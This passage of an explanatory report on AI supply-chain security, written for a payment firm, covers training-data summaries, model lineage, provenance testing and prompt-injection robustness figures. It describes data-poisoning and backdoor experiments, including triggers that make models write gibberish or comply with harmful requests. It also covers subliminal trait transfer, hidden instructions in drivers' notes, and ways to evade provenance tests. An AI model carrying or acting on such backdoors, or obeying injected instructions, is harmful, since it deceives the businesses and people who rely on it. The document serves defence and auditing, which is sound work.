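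The cut-off date was 31 December 2025, so the counts are a poor guide to what any one developer publishes now. The selection also excluded agents built for a single field and agents not open to the public. The first criterion would have excluded the logistics company's agent, and the second might have too.

### A card for the partner's agent

The logistics company could fill in a card like the one below, in which every entry is invented. The last column shows whether the payment firm can check each entry from outside.

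| Subject | Entry | Can the firm check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The logistics company, with a named security contact | **Yes.** Compare the entry with the contract, and write to the contact |
| Version | 2.3, with 30 days' notice of changes | **Partly.** Repeating saved queries exposes some unannounced changes |
| Purpose | Confirms that the recipient has signed for an order. Does not confirm the condition of the goods | **Yes.** Compare a sample of replies with signed delivery notes |
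| Output | Order number, date and one of four fixed statuses; no free text | **Yes.** The harness can reject any other reply |
| Login | A token that allows the firm to read its own deliveries | **Partly.** Requests without a token should fail, but a test with another customer's order needs the company's help |
| Model | A hosted frontier model, with its name and version | **No** |
| Tools and permissions | Searches the tracking database and reads drivers' notes; cannot edit records or send messages | **No** |
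| Untrusted text | Drivers' notes and recipients' comments | **Partly.** With the company's consent, a driver can put a harmless instruction in the note for a test delivery |
| Memory | Keeps the firm's queries for 90 days; carries nothing over between customers | **No** |
| Autonomy | Answers without human review | **Partly.** An answer within seconds makes review unlikely, but a slow answer proves nothing |
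| Other agents | Passes queries about foreign deliveries to one subcontractor's agent | **No** |
| Tests | Instructions hidden in 200 drivers' notes produced 6 false confirmations (3%) in version 2.2. No outside testing | **No**, unless the company shares the notes and a test account |
| Known limitation | Sometimes reports a partial delivery as complete | **Yes.** Look for partial deliveries in the sample |

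The firm can check most of what passes between the two companies but very little of what happens inside the partner's system. The entries on tools, memory and other agents would therefore be worth writing into the contract, so that the logistics company is liable if they are false.

The company tested version 2.2 but now runs version 2.3, so the 3% figure may no longer hold. Even if it does, a fraudster who can write a driver's note might get a false confirmation after a few dozen attempts. The firm could accept the agent's confirmation for small invoices and require a clerk to see the signed delivery note for large ones.

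## Training-data summaries: what they reveal about security

A model can learn anything in its training data, including text that an attacker put there or a password that somebody published by mistake. The payment firm cannot see the data behind its hosted model, but it can read the public summary of training content that Article 53 of the AI Act requires. California's AB 2013 requires a similar disclosure. Neither law is mainly about security, but a careful reader can learn from the summaries how outsiders could have reached the data, though not whether any did.

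### The Commission's template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that developers, including those of open-source models, must follow. Its stated aims include helping copyright holders, protecting personal data and letting builders judge how diverse the data are. The first part identifies the model and gives the size of the data in broad ranges, the latest collection date and the languages. The middle part lists the sources, with a level of detail that depends on the kind of source. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

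| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, meaning those above 3% of all the public data of that type (text, images and so on); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names only if the public already knows them; otherwise a general description |
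| Crawled web pages | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; the period; the kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (for small companies, 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer) |
| User data | Whether the developer used conversations with the model or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, with links to their summaries; information about other models |
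| Anything else | A description, for example of scanned books or examples that paid experts wrote |

The Commission requires little detail about licensed data because the rightsholders, as parties to the contracts, already know what they licensed. To protect trade secrets, it does not require disclosure of the exact mix of sources. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the size ranges often group very different models together. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit.

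The template excludes material that a model only reads while running, unless the model is also trained on it. The summary therefore doesn't cover the payment agent's stored notes or the emails it reads. Developers who keep training a model must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change, so a hosted model's summary can be months behind the version the firm is using.

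### Two published summaries

Developers were slow to publish training-data summaries. By January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission could start imposing fines. By December, the tracker on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to lack one.

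The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open models.

| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Latest data | "Some data" from no later than 6 August 2026 | 28 April 2026, for the main training stage |
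| Public datasets | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages; the rest by kind only | 18 large datasets by name, with links, and a full list elsewhere |
| Licensed and private data | Partnerships and private datasets, without names | None |
| Crawled pages | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site but no domain names | "Yes", with no details |
| User data | From individuals who use products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings | None |
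| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models | "Yes", with no details |
| Personal data | Filters to reduce it | Filters to remove it from text, and a training method that limits memorisation |

OpenAI's summary lists document-sharing and community sites, where almost anyone can post, among the sources of its training data. Builders cannot look up a particular site in the summary, although the template calls for domain names. OpenAI answers "no" to whether it used interactions with the model, but under the next question it describes using interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. Presumably "the model" means Astra itself, which was not yet on the market. The crawl period starts more than two years before OpenAI's founding in December 2015, so either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates refer to something other than the crawler's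 visits.

With Apertus, a builder can download the named datasets and search them for a suspicious phrase, a test question or a supplier's bank details. The developers have also published much of the filtering code, which the builder would need to work out what data remained. However, searching trillions of tokens takes a lot of computing power and finds only what the builder thinks to look for. The two unexplained "yes" answers are gaps, and OpenAI gives more information than the Swiss institute about both crawling and synthetic data.

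The AI Accountability Lab gave the training-data summary for Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Those grades measure how well a developer filled in the template, so a model trained on poisoned data could still have a summary with top marks.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians and, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, anyone who substantially modifies one. A builder that retrains a model and offers the result to the public may therefore have to publish its own disclosure. The payment firm's classifier falls outside the law because it sorts documents and doesn't generate content.

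California's AB 2013 calls for 12 kinds of information about training data. ConductAtlas' *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency* lists, among others, the sources, the number of data points, the period the data cover, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the bill's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted users to be able to compare systems and mitigate their shortcomings. Security readers want much the same, but the law only requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets.

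Mondaq reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their disclosures by the deadline. Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short text that touches on each of the 12 categories and Anthropic's as more structured. Both are general, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) notes that they omit details of individual datasets that companies consider competitively sensitive. AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. xAI sued to block it on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, arguing that the law is unconstitutional.

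### Could outsiders have planted data?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

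Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

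Souly and colleagues also ran experiments closer to the classifier's situation, in which they fine-tuned an existing open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still did about as well on ordinary tests, so a buyer who ran them would not have noticed the attack.

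These results don't show that 250 web pages could make a frontier model approve a false invoice. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent take particular actions might need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, far less than Astra or Apertus 1.5. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that follows pretraining. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a related backdoor that switched the model from English to German. An attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters.

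The quantities involved nevertheless show how little a summary can exclude. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so:

- 250 documents contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens;
- in the 13-billion-parameter model's data, that is 420,000 ÷ 260 billion, or about 0.00016%;
- in 17 trillion tokens, the amount of text behind Apertus 1.5, it would be about 0.0000025%, or one token in 40 million.

Under the template's 3% rule, a developer with a collection of that size could leave a public dataset of 500 billion tokens unnamed, and that dataset would be more than a million times larger than the poison. Even if the developer went beyond the template and gave each source's share to a hundredth of a per cent, that hundredth would represent 1.7 billion tokens, about 4,000 times the poison. More decimal places would not solve the problem, because the poisoned pages can sit inside a widely trusted source.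 Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

A summary does help a builder list the ways an attacker could get malicious data into training. For Astra, these include public web pages, users' conversations, data from partners, and examples that OpenAI's vendors create. Vendors are easy to overlook, but Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who produce fine-tuning data. The payment firm should assume that a backdoor is possible and rely on limits outside the model, such as the bank's list of approved accounts.

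### Could the model reproduce personal or secret data?

Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. Someone who types the start of a leaked document may get the rest, including any names, account numbers or passwords in it. OpenAI's summary mentions filters that reduce personal information but gives no measure of how much remains. Anthropic acknowledges in its notice on model training that it may incidentally process personal data about people who have never signed up for its services.

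The Apertus team tries to prevent memorisation during training with a technique called Goldfish loss, which leaves out an average of one token in 50 from what the model learns to predict. When the model reproduces a passage, it has to guess at those points and tends to drift from the original. The institute claims that this prevents word-for-word copying beyond 50 tokens, and refers readers to its technical report for results. This helps against the copying of articles and books, but a password or bank account number is usually much shorter than 50 tokens, so the model could still reproduce it in full. Removing such data depends on the filter for personal data.

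The firm also needs to know whether its own invoices could be used to train a future model. The user-data entry in OpenAI's summary describes individuals who use its products, and the template excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, so a business customer will find the answer in its contract.

### Did the training data include test questions?

If a model's training data included a test, its score on that test can reflect memory more than ability. The developer may then report excellent resistance to a public collection of prompt injections when the model has learned to recognise those particular texts but might still follow a new one.

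A test first published after a developer finished collecting training data cannot have leaked into that data through the web. But developers often collect data until shortly before release, so for most tests the collection date cannot rule out a leak. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives July 2026 as the latest date for some data, and the model was released on 23 July. The summary also lists datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers commonly post their tests.

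The template has no entry for decontamination, the removal of known test questions from training data. If the data is open, a builder can search it for those questions. If it isn't, the builder should ask which tests' questions the developer removed and how the developer looked for reworded copies, or write its own test attacks and keep them private.

### Did other models' outputs shape the model?

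The template requires model providers to name any general-purpose models on the market that generated training data, which builders can't learn from the Model Documentation Form. These names matter because some traits can pass from one model to another through generated text. OpenAI names three of its own models but none of the third-party models it used. Anthropic gives only types, such as large language models and speech-to-text models.

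Even a complete synthetic-data entry would miss some model-written material. Developers report public datasets under public data, even when a model produced the content, and the template does not count captions that a model adds to existing images as synthetic data. Recap-DataComp-1B, one of the image datasets behind Apertus 1.5, consists of web images with new captions written by a model. A builder has to follow the link to find out which model wrote them.

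### What a security reader needs

Developers could easily improve their summaries by giving collection dates for each source. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated releases, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers who use the archive don't say which release they used. If a website's owner later reports that attackers controlled its pages for two weeks in March, a builder with the release dates can check whether the model could have learned from those pages, but a builder who knows only that the data was collected over 13 years can't.

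Developers should also describe how they looked for tampering and what they found. They already publish figures on what other filters remove. Schlag (2026), in a presentation on Apertus, reports that respecting website owners' opt-outs removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data. A comparable entry on poisoning could state how many documents the developer removed for hidden text or suspicious repetition, and who checked the contractors' work. The entry would be stronger evidence if the developer had also planted harmless poisoned documents and counted how many the filter caught.

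If the data are open, the summary should include a hash of each dataset as the developer used it, because the files behind a link can change. Some image datasets contain only web addresses, so whoever controls an address can replace the picture.

Results from tests for memorisation and for triggers would help even if the data stay secret. To measure memorisation, a developer can give the model the openings of several thousand training passages and report how often it continues them word for word. The developer can also plant invented passwords in the data before training and try to extract them afterwards, which tests for the short secrets that matter most to the payment firm. Tests for triggers are weaker evidence, because the tester has to guess which trigger an attacker chose. A developer that finds none should therefore report how many deliberately planted triggers the same search detected.

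The person who fine-tuned the classifier could do much of this by hand. If 250 of 5,000 invoices were poisoned, that would be 5% of the set, and a reviewer could read all 5,000.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold the exact mixture of sources and filters, which developers find through expensive experiments, but a poor reason to withhold the release number of a public archive or the result of a memorisation test. Open Future (2024), a group that campaigned for a detailed template, argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket justification for withholding information when there are legitimate reasons to publish it. Apertus shows that full disclosure is technically possible, but it is a public project with less to lose from imitation.

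Copyright suits give developers another motive to withhold details, though developers don't cite it in their summaries. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. A list of domains would give other claimants evidence. That is a weak justification for omitting the list, since one of the Act's stated reasons for requiring the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their claims. It also doesn't justify withholding security tests, which developers can report without naming any works.

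The concern about helping attackers deserves more weight. A list of sources cannot help anyone poison a model that has finished training, but an attacker could use it to choose where to plant text for the next one. Publishing filters is riskier, because an attacker can revise a poisoned page until it passes. Souly and colleagues faced a similar choice and published their study's findings but not its code or data. They reasoned that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about an attack, because defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has acted. That reasoning supports publishing test results, dates and the number of documents removed, while sharing the exact filter rules only with auditors. It applies less well to closed data, which only the developer can inspect.

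## Model lineage: what a model inherits from its parents

Reading every invoice in the classifier's fine-tuning set would check only the last stage of its training. The classifier began as someone else's model, which may itself have come from another. Its lineage record should list these ancestors and the steps between them. The payment firm needs that record to find out whether a fault in an older model could affect the classifier.

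### Six kinds of descent

| Kind | What the developer does | What carries over | Is it among Hugging Face's parent tags? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training an existing model on new examples | All the weights, which the new training then alters | Yes |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone | The whole original model, since the add-on does nothing without it | Yes |
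| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | Something from each parent | Yes |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights at lower precision to save memory | Nearly everything, with small rounding errors | Yes |
| Distillation | Trains a model on another model's outputs | Behaviour that shows in the outputs, but no weights | No |
| AI feedback | Has one model judge another's answers during training | The judging model's preferences, such as what to refuse | No |

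Most adapters that matter here use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, LoRA leaves it fixed and learns two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the model runs with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r sets the size of the adapter's two small tables, and α sets how strongly they change the original weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. Anyone who downloads only the adapter still has to get the original model, and any faults in that model come with it.

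A model can descend from others in more than one way. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, were trained on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model but started from other developers' weights. Chae and colleagues note that both the MIT licence and the terms of the original base models apply to them. A tag that names only the base model would omit the larger DeepSeek model. The audit of 500 cards found that developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way.

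Many uploaders leave out even the parents that the tags can record. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found a parent tag on 29.6% of them and a training-dataset tag on 7.1%. The share of derived models with a parent tag is higher than 29.6%, because the total includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) estimates that more than 60% of the map of relationships between models is unknown, mainly because uploaders do not name parents.

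### The two-million-model study

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed the family trees of models on Hugging Face from the parents that uploaders declare. They collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models on the site, then downloaded the model cards. Where a tag named a model's parent, they linked the two and recorded whether the child was a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantisation. One tree starts from a model in IBM's Granite series and contains 147 models over five generations. Its base model has 18 children, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantisations, and only two of the fine-tunes have descendants. Elsewhere on the site, some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

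Among 320,065 parent-child links, the child model had a different licence from its parent in 14.98% of cases, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms. A builder who reads only the child's licence may therefore break the parent's without knowing it. Licence changes are also a security concern, because an uploader who drops the parent's licence terms may have dropped its safety warnings too.

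Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. Models in family trees almost always had a card, compared with 67.04% of all models, and the median card length was 238 words. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A shorter card loses nothing if it links to a complete one and describes only what changed, but readers then have to collect the limitations from every ancestor's card.

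The study can't show what uploaders didn't declare. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families because each appears on the site as its own base model. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can simply omit the tag. If people who relabel licences also tend to omit parent models, 14.98% understates how often licences change.

Better tools could remove some of the work that leads to these gaps. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* proposes a machine-readable record that links each model to the models it was built from and the models built from it. Developers would fill in only the differences when a model inherits most of its design. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could pass on lineage information automatically each time someone fine-tunes or re-releases a model. Both ideas would help honest uploaders but would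 not stop someone from deliberately presenting a fine-tuned model as new.

### What passes down, and what gets lost

A fine-tuned model starts with every weight of its parent, including any that hold a backdoor, and further training may not remove it. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean training weakened a language-switching backdoor gradually, so a short fine-tune may leave much of a backdoor in place. The backdoor's effect could also change. A trigger that made the base model write gibberish could not do so in a classifier that returns only labels, but it might still push an invoice towards the wrong label. A test that looks for gibberish would miss this, so the firm would have to test for wrong labels separately.

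Builders also can't assume that a model keeps its parent's good behaviour. Souly and colleagues showed in an attack on a Llama model that fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, at least when a trigger is present, with little effect on its scores in ordinary tests. If the payment firm had its hosted model fine-tuned on past correspondence, it could no longer rely on the developer's prompt injection results and would need to repeat the tests.

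Merging models adds the risk that one bad parent affects the result. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) cites a paper on this risk, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", by Hammoud and others (2024).

Related models also make the same unusual mistakes, which matters for attacks. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 multiple-choice questions on which the model Qwen-2.5-7B consistently gave a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom gave. Its instruction-tuned descendant chose the same answer on 39 of the 40. Qwen3-1.7B, which has a similar name but is classed by the researchers as unrelated, did so on only 10. The gap was narrower on 40 random questions, with 32 matches for the descendant and 21 for Qwen3-1.7B.

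The experiment compared answers and did not include attacks. Still, an attacker looking for an invoice layout that fools the payment firm's classifier would benefit from practising on the public base model, where nobody limits or logs the attempts. A layout that works there is a reasonable one to try first on the classifier. The result also shows that a shared brand name doesn't reliably indicate shared lineage.

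### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Distillation seems safer than copying weights, because a developer can read the training examples and remove the bad ones. Work on subliminal learning has cast some doubt on this. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) and repeat them with variations. The basic procedure has four steps:

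1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They put 50 questions to the student, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

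The student model names cats more often after training on data that contains only numbers, and a person reading that data would have found nothing to remove.

Nief and colleagues show that the effect is real but fragile. It rises and then falls as the rank of the LoRA adapter grows. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, while dolphins showed no effect at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1.

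How strongly a student model shows an inherited trait also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a model's input. One student was trained, under the default prompt for Qwen models, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. At the best rank, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure fell to 19.9%. Another student, trained under the ChatGPT prompt, reached 97.9% with that prompt and never exceeded 1.0% with the Qwen one.

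Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour, which is reassuring about accidental inheritance, at least with open models. It is less reassuring for hosted models, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. Adapters are also a very common way to fine-tune, so an effect that occurs only with them is not a rare case. None of these experiments tried to transmit a habit such as approving invoices from a certain supplier, which is far more complex than a preference for wolves.

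A trait that appears only under wording familiar from training behaves much like a backdoor with a trigger, so a builder should test a model with the exact system prompt it will use in operation. The lineage record should also state whether the model that generated any training examples shares a base model with the one trained on them.

### Testing parentage from a model's answers

If the uploader declares no parent, the firm can look for one statistically. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It relies on the observation that a derived model usually continues a text as its parent would. The difficulty is that unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the test has to measure how much agreement is normal. To check whether model *g* derives from model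 *f*, it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose control models that resemble *f* in purpose and ability but are certainly not ancestors of *g*.
2. Draw random short prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".
3. Send the same prompts to all the models and keep only the first token of each reply.
4. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which *f* and *g* give the same token, and the corresponding share μᵢ for *g* and each control.
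5. For each control, use a z-test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, to calculate how likely a lead as large as μ − μᵢ would be by chance.
6. Sort these probabilities from smallest to largest. With *m* controls and a 5% limit on false alarms, the smallest must not exceed 0.05/*m*, the next 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This correction, the Holm-Bonferroni method, allows for the fact that several comparisons offer several chances of a fluke.
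7. Declare *f* the parent only if every comparison passes.

In an invented example, *g* agrees with *f* on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with three controls on 310, 290 and 250. The lead of 110 for *f* over the closest control is about five standard errors, so the test reports a parent. If the closest control had agreed on 400 prompts, the lead would be 20, and a lead at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The test would not report a parent because 18% is above its 5% threshold.

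Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. They mostly used a harder version of the task, in which the test has to pick the parent out of all the original models in the collection. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true ones. Using more prompts found more parents but also produced more false matches, because the test picked up weak similarities between unrelated models. Choosing the most informative prompts gave similar accuracy with 500 prompts.

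Several things can defeat the test:

- **Poor controls.** With four controls drawn at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported parents were correct. A coding model looks like the child of any other coding model if all the controls are general ones.
- **Heavy retraining.** The true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other, which limits what any test of this kind can find.
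- **Deliberate evasion.** A seller who knows about the test could alter the model's outputs. Nikolić and colleagues did not test this.
- **Different prompt formats.** A base model receives plain text, whereas a chat model usually receives text inside a template that marks who is speaking.

Zhang and colleagues measured the last problem when they compared the test by Nikolić and colleagues with their own. They report AUC, the probability that a true relative scores higher than an unrelated model, where 0.5 is chance. The Nikolić test scored 0.556 when some pairs used different formats and 0.988 when every model received plain text. An auditor should therefore use the same format for every model, but often can't choose the format when testing someone else's hosted service.

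Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, avoids much of this difficulty by comparing choices instead of wording. It gives the suspect model 40 such multiple-choice questions, with the options in four different orders, and counts how often the suspect repeats the source's odd answers. On 770 pairs of models, it identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones, with an AUC of 0.967. With plain text throughout, its AUC was slightly lower than the older method's, though it still found more relatives at the same 1% false-alarm limit. These figures come from the method's inventors, who did not test it against sellers trying to evade it either. Because the questions come mainly from one public set, a seller could train a model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on a score alone.

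### Testing parentage from the weights

Neither method suits the payment firm's classifier, which returns a label and can't continue a sentence or answer a quiz. But the firm has the classifier's weights, which allow a stronger test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these units, in an arbitrary order. Training starts from random numbers, so the 50th unit in one model has no particular connection with the 50th in another trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs fall in the same positions. In independent models they do so only by chance, so the firm can calculate exactly how likely its result would be if the models were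 independent.

Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. These included pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The test did not flag two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starting points, so similar training alone does not produce a false positive.

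Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats this simple version without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, using two different signals inside the layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling affects both signals alike, so it doesn't change whether the pairings agree. The second version lacks the mathematical guarantee of the first, but it separated related from unrelated pairs of models in all the cases they tried, even after retraining single layers from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to particular layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B.

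The tests can show that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether both are children of the same parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) addresses the question of direction by using patterns in the weights to reconstruct a family graph of more than 500 models. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation. A student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent by definition, even if all its training examples came from one teacher. To learn about distillation, the firm depends on what the developer discloses.

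### The classifier's lineage record

A parent tag names only the model one step up, so the firm has to follow the chain and ask about anything the tags can't express. The record might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Step | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A research institute trained a small language model from random weights and released it as version 1.0 | The institute's model card |
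| Fine-tuning | A software company trained all the weights further on business letters and released version 2.1 | Parent tag; the firm's own comparison of the weights agrees |
| Adapter | The uploader trained a LoRA adapter on 5,000 documents and added it permanently to the weights, which made the classifier | Model card; the uploader's email |
| Labels | A hosted chat model labelled 3,000 of the documents and the uploader labelled the rest | The uploader's email only; nobody recorded the chat model's version |
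| Quantisation | Another user stored the classifier at 8 bits per weight, and the firm runs this copy | Parent tag |
| Not known | Whether the business letters included text that a model wrote | The software company has not replied |

The evidence column keeps the firm from treating an unsupported statement as a fact. The exact file at each step also needs an identifier, such as a file hash. The labels are the entry most likely to be missing from a public card, because the chat model that produced them contributed no weights to the classifier. But if the chat model mistook certain advertisements for invoices, the classifier has learned to do the same.

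Now suppose researchers find a backdoor in version 1.0 of the base model. The firm, or anyone else with models from this family, can go down the tree and decide which ones to review:

| Model | Descent | Does it need review? |
|---|---|---|
| The software company's model | Fine-tuned from the base | Yes |
| The classifier, original and 8-bit copies | Two and three steps below the base | Yes, starting with the 8-bit copy, because the firm uses it for payments |
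| A contract summariser | Fine-tuned from the software company's model | Yes, although its purpose is different |
| A merge of the summariser with an unrelated model | Part of its weights come from the base | Yes, because nobody can tell in advance how much of the backdoor remains |
| A small sorting model from another base, trained on the classifier's labels | Distilled | Yes, but later. It has none of the faulty weights, though it may have learned wrong labels if the trigger was in its documents |
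| A model fine-tuned from version 0.9 of the base | An earlier release | No, if the institute confirms that the backdoor first appeared in 1.0 |
| An invoice reader with no declared parent | Unknown | Yes, until a comparison of the weights rules out a shared origin |

The software company's model, the summariser and the merge would be unaffected if the fault were instead in the uploader's 5,000 documents. The classifier, its 8-bit copy and the sorting model would need review, and so would the invoice reader until a comparison of the weights ruled out a shared origin.

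Correcting a base model does not repair the models already derived from it. Their developers have to rebuild them from the corrected version, and someone who fine-tuned a free classifier in their spare time may never do so. A firm that uses the classifier would then have to find another or repeat the fine-tuning itself, which it can do only if it has the fine-tuning documentation.

A large company may not know which of its models belong to the family. For this situation, Nikolić and colleagues point out that an auditor can collect the replies of the faulty model and the controls once and reuse them for every suspect model. Suppose that 20 of a company's 200 models descend from the faulty base. At the error rates that Zhang and colleagues report, a screening test would find about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 2 of the other 180. The false alarms would create a little extra work, but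 the two missed models would stay in use with the backdoor. If the researchers have published the trigger, the company should try it on all 200 models.

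## Robustness results and how to read them

Once researchers have published a backdoor's trigger, a company can test its models with that phrase. Prompt injection is harder to test for, because an attacker can word a hidden instruction in countless ways. Developers can only try a sample of attacks and report how many worked, usually as an attack success rate. Attacks on one model succeeded 0% of the time in one test and 78.6% in another, so builders need to know how a developer measured a rate before relying on it.

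### The tests a builder needs

An agent builder needs prompt injection results for every channel through which strangers' text reaches the model. For the payment agent, these channels are emails and their attachments, replies from the accounting tool and messages from the logistics company's agent. They would also include web pages for an agent that browses, and whatever the screen shows for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking.

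The 0% and the 78.6% come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as VentureBeat reports. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. Newer models are much more resistant, but their resistance is still uneven. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). The payment agent reads PDFs and doesn't click through screens, so an average over all channels could overstate or understate the model's resistance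 in that agent.

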